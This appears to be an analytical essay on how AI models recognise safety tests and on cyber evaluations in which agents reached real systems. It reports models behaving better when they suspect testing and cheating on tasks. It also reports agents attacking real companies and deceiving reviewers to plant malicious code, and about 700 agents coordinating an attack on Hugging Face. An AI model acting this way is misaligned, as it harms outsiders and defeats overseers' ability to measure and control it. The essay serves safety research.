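In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured in two ways whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. They first gave records of the model's earlier work to a fresh copy of it and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy correctly identified 99.99% of the records that came from a set of tests for scheming, in which a model might secretly pursue its own aims. But when they checked GPT-5.2's reasoning during those tests, it mentioned only 26.8% of the time that its alignment was being tested.

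GPT-5.2 probably suspected a test in more than 26.8% of runs but fewer than 99.99%. The upper figure is probably too high because a model may recognise a test when asked without having thought about it beforehand. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats mentions as a lower bound on awareness. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of them.

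Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* reports that, for each of six open models, a simple classifier could use this activity to partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones. But a model may contain this information without using it to decide what to do.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also change during training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. An early version of a model may therefore not reliably show how often the finished one will suspect a test.

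The system cards that companies publish with new models suggest that silent awareness of tests was common in 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports an improvement over Opus 4.5 on spoken awareness, but adds that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

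Anthropic's most detailed figures come from a method in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29%, but this counts every record in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not that affected its choices. Comparing this figure with the later ones therefore can't show how fast awareness is growing.

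Cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't tell whether the real misbehaviour rate is higher or lower than the measured one.

### Two per cent and twenty per cent

Suppose an AI agent deletes files without permission in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't, and that the suspicion causes the difference. If s is the share of test runs in which it is suspicious, the measured rate is

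2% × s + 20% × (1 − s).

| Share of test runs with suspicion | Measured rate of deletion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 2% |

Suppose that last year's version of the agent suspected a test in 30% of runs and this year's version does so in 80%. The measured rate falls from 14.6% to 5.6%, and the company announces that it has cut unauthorised deletions by more than 60%. In real use, where neither version suspects a test, both still delete files in 20% of cases. Running the test ten thousand more times would only make the 5.6% estimate more precise.

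The company might try to correct the figure by discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test. If the new version mentions only half of its suspicions, this removes 40% of all runs and leaves 60%. Two-thirds of those still involve a suspicion the agent doesn't mention, so the corrected rate is 8%, which is closer to the true rate of 20% but still far below it.

If the agent recognised every test, its results would provide no information about how it behaves when it isn't suspicious. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point formally. It distinguishes between a fragile model, which has picked up habits that match how tests usually look, and a strategic one, which behaves differently in tests because doing so serves its aims. Evaluators can't tell the two apart from test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence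 of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Suspicion wouldn't distort the results if the agent behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic aims for this in its guidelines for Claude, where it allows Claude to point out that it may be in a test but advises it "to behave as if the consequences may be real". This is sensible because agents in several cyber tests in 2026 acted on real systems.

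### What the model thinks the test is for

Adding a sentence about testing to some runs and not others gives better evidence than sorting runs by what the model wrote. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat and, in some runs, told them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that addition, cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

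This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model believed it was being tested. But the result raises doubts about Fable 5.2's good score on the wider set of tasks, where it cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a public coding task whose flaws had not been planted as bait. A model that is honest mainly when a trap is easy to spot would produce this pattern.

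Telling a model that somebody may read its answers can have a similar effect. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a study in which ten models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. When told that their answers might be monitored, the models followed the rule more often, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The increase also depended on which value conflicted with the rule. A single correction for each model therefore wouldn't work, because one that fits a test of sympathy might be wrong for a test of autonomy.

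In all these cases, models followed rules more closely when they had reason to suspect a test, but OpenAI has found the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real cases.

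This is probably because many of them misunderstood the test. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. The models made these guesses themselves, so the comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

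This matters for wargames, where the purpose of the test is often unclear. In Payne's wargame, one model might treat the exercise as a test of strategic skill and escalate to win, while another might treat it as a test of safety and hold back. Part of the difference between the hawk and the madman could then come from how each interpreted the experiment. Researchers could check this by telling a third of the players that the game measures how well they win, a third that it measures how well they avoid war, and the rest nothing. If the rate of nuclear use differed a lot between these groups, the original rate would be a poor guide to what the model would do as a real adviser.

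### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid much of the problem by building tests from records of real use. Suppose a ChatGPT user has spent five messages planning a trip and asks in the sixth what the hotels will cost in total. The researchers remove identifying details and keep the conversation only up to that message. An unreleased OpenAI model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. Repeating this with a large random sample of conversations gives a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Later, the researchers measure the actual rate in the same way and compare it with the forecast.

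The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.2 had difficulty distinguishing the replayed conversations from real ones. When asked directly, it classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests. Many of the real conversations it misclassified seem to have come from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

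Replaying correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare. Prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused problems before predicted it in only 7 of the 13. The rates forecast by replaying differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.75 on average. For GPT-5.4, where the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the actual rates, replaying did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. That assumption is hard to beat when many rates stay about the same, but replaying was closer than it in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

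The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the replay software and the real service, not on changes in what users ask. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

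Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they use tools. When an agent tries to read a file or send a message, researchers have to supply a believable response without giving an untested model access to real systems. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original record, the code and examples of past responses. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, the judge chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time.

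A more capable judge might still notice a difference. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a conversation is a replay. Outside researchers also lack access to OpenAI's private records. When Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose to a factor of 2.44. OpenAI says forecasts from public chats are least accurate for technical work and for agents, where use has changed most.

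Replaying also can't find a behaviour that the recorded situations never trigger. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. A model with new capabilities may also meet situations that no earlier user created. This problem is worse for wargames, because defence ministries have no archive of nuclear crises in which a language model gave advice.

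The ministry may have records of smaller incidents, though. If staff had used a model to help respond to a border arrest, researchers could replay that conversation up to the request for advice and see what a new model recommends. They could then put the same facts into a wargame about Tessia and Orlund. If the model recommends talks in the replayed conversation and air strikes in the game, the ministry learns that the game's setting changes the advice, and roughly by how much.

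## Cyber tests in 2026 that reached real systems

Nobody can check Payne's figures against real conduct, because no ministry has records of an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis. Hacking tests allow such a check. In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to attack only practice networks attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people. Researchers then rebuilt several of these situations as simulations.

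Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI agent gets a fictional scenario and a practice network and must find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The agent works for hours without supervision. Testers usually switch off the cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking in the public versions of the models, to measure the most a model can do.

### An open connection in July

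The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one such evaluation 122 times with seven models in July. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

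Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

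The set-up made overstepping more likely. Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or deceive people. But agents overstepped even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### A similar attack in a simulation

In September, AISI published a test of the same kind of behaviour in which everything outside the practice network was also simulated. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The Astra and Sol percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 and 3 attacks respectively. If that is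 the sample size, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The two tests differ in too many ways for anyone to compare 29.2% with 10 runs out of 122.

| | Live test | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five others | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 |
| Internet | Real | Simulated |
| Starting point | The challenge itself | A summary of earlier failed attempts |
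| Instructions | No ban on targeting outsiders | A later version listed what was in scope |
| What counted | Any unsanctioned action | A completed supply-chain attack |
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off |
| Who could refuse the code | Real maintainers | Simulated reviewers |

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both the simulated and the live runs, which allows a narrow comparison. It completed no supply-chain attack in 35 live runs. If its true rate were the simulated 6.3%, it would complete none in 35 independent runs about 10% of the time, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts that rate.

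Whether an attack is completed also depends on how its target responds. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, from Punto Informatico, reports that the agent in the simulation deceived the reviewer into approving the malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July refused. The 29.2% therefore depends partly on how gullible the simulated reviewers were, and counting attempts would reveal more about the model.

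Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused. However, Help Net Security reports that Astra still completed some attacks after AISI had explicitly limited the test to a list of local systems.

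OpenAI, however, reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings could both be true if Astra behaves better in most situations and worse in this one. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card described them. A customer who saw only the overall result would have had no reason to check whether Astra did worse in particular situations.

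### What Claude took to be real

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open. OpenAI's models had a similar accident in an Irregular test, breaking into a real website that had the same name as the exercise's fictional company (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which also covers AISI's case).

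Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* quotes Anthropic's July report as saying that when Claude came across real systems, "it treated them as part of the exercise". On this account, Claude took actions that had real effects while believing they were simulated.

In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had since replayed the runs from chosen points, changed the evidence the model saw and checked whether it still attacked. The results differed a lot between models.

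Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user of a fictional company's chat application when it found a real company with almost the same name, which it identified as real. When researchers paused the run to question it, it called the company real 89% of the time but claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time. Evidence that the business had existed for years did not change its behaviour. A notice saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

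An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded it was a complete replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Forkast reports that in July Anthropic called this the behaviour it most wanted to see and noted that only the newest of the three models had shown it. But when researchers replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the encouraging result from July may just have been luck.

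Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that inspect new software. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated. But when researchers showed the evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly concluded that it was dealing with real systems after only 1 in every 100 actions.

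At one point in the run, making the surroundings look more real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

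None of this suggests that the models wanted to hurt anyone. They kept pursuing the flag, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. But Mythos 5 carried on despite good evidence that the systems were real, and its belief leaned towards whatever allowed the work to continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the willingness to risk harm for the task recklessness.

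AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident in October. It repeatedly told Mythos 5, in a summary of the work so far, that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate didn't fall. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a clear enough statement stopped the model, but the two teams studied different incidents and delivered the information differently. Where the information appears may matter a lot. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

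The biased reasoning also misled an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness. When Anthropic gave the monitor the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

### Rebuilding the incidents

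Anthropic then put eight of its models into two simulations of these situations. One was a capture-the-flag task that the model could solve only by leaving the permitted area. The other was ordinary programming work that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where it runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted sandbox escape |
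|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The simulation correctly singles out Mythos 5 in the first column but is less reliable for the other models. Opus 4.7 scored only 22%, even though it had attacked a real company in four runs. The order of the models also changes in the second column. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's own figures are higher for Sonnet 4.6.

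The rates are harder to interpret. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the simulated runs, but overstepped in 21% of AISI's live ones. Part of the gap probably comes from Anthropic's automated auditor, a program that runs the simulated world and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

A third figure for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's October replays of AISI's incident. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But the replays all started from one point in a run that had gone wrong. If a quarter of ordinary runs reached such a point, and no attacks began anywhere else, the overall attack rate would be about 21%.

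The simulation also produced nothing like what Opus 4.7 did on the real internet, where it attacked a company it had recognised as real. In every harmful run by Mythos 5, the model treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

In these tests, the newer models behaved worse when they thought nothing was real, so a simulation could make them look more dangerous than they are. The blackmail experiment had the opposite problem, because Claude behaved better when it thought it was being tested and so could look safer than it was. More realistic surroundings hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, so its simulated results may be a better guide to its real conduct than its better-behaved successors' results are to theirs.

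### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved hundreds of agents, while each of Anthropic's incidents involved one. It took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had probably carried out the attack, and its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) traces the attack to them.

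METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was not their main aim. In July, the programmer Simon Willison described the attack as an attempt to get the solutions to the test (Willison, 2026). The difference matters in practice because a company that moves the answers somewhere safer removes one reason to break in, but agents could still break in to learn how they will be scored.

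None of the simulations described earlier had predicted coordination on this scale. Payne's games had two players, the AGI race had four, and each town in Emergence World had ten residents. Light Society had a billion agents, but they could only change their opinions. The attack is good evidence for the safety researchers who want to simulate large populations of agents, but when they argued for this, they didn't predict that agents would build a message board or how many would join an attack.

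The seven hundred agents count as one run in an estimate of how often such attacks happen, because a few agents posted a plan and the others then responded to it.

Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack. The model faces a task it can't complete honestly, and it can find a message board where other agents have left notes on how to attack Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked. Researchers had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and it attacked in 38% of runs. This result fits METR's reading, which also links the attack to an interest in the score. But the designers wrote the notes and only one agent was present, so the simulation tests whether an agent will follow a bad example and can't show how 1,200 agents come to set one.

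AISI says that information from past incidents is valuable for building tests and that it could scale up this method substantially, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an open problem. This is an example of Schelling's impossibility theorem, which says that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. It was easy to put a message board into a simulation after July, but harder to think of doing so before then.

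### Warnings from simulation, or an objective without limits

Earlier tests had given some warning. On 21 July, four days before its own incident began, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anthropic had already seen Claude Fable 5 justify price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing hadn't led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The earlier simulations had shown that agents would cheat and make excuses, but not that they would do so for hours against strangers.

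Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) that AI agents don't "go rogue". He says that developers who don't specify what software may do shouldn't be surprised when it pursues every option for reaching its goal, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. He worries mainly that talk of rogue agents makes the companies look helpless. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given the open connection and the disabled filters.

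Anthropic's replays support much of this. None of its prompts had stated which systems were in scope. The unreleased research model began exploring the internet after its target machine shut down. When researchers gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so within four turns of the shutdown in every replay. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but an error in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into an outside organisation's system.

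However, models behaved very differently from the same starting point. Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of replays, while three other models attacked in at most 13%. The missing limits can't explain that gap, or why Astra sometimes attacked after AISI had spelled out the scope. Training probably accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic had prepared exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task, but left them out of Mythos 5's final training. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

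The open-ended objective helps explain why an agent keeps looking for another way in, and the agent's training affects what it does when the only way in is through somebody else's system. Desai's point about responsibility applies to both, because the developers chose the training and the testers wrote the instructions.

### A harder network in December

In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

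Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. The network was small and had no real users, no security team responded to the attack, and the models ran without their safeguards. An error in the set-up also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

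Zero Energy measures ability, since the models attacked a target AISI assigned them. It doesn't show whether they would attack somebody else's network if they got stuck. AISI could test this by making the flag unreachable, adding a simulated outside company with weaker defences, and giving the agent a clear way to stop.

Repeating the Hugging Face attack under controlled conditions would cost much more than a crisis game between two language models because it would need computing on a very large scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, one simulation with 1,200 agents would cost about $200,000, and a hundred simulations, half with a shared message board and half without, would cost about $20 million.
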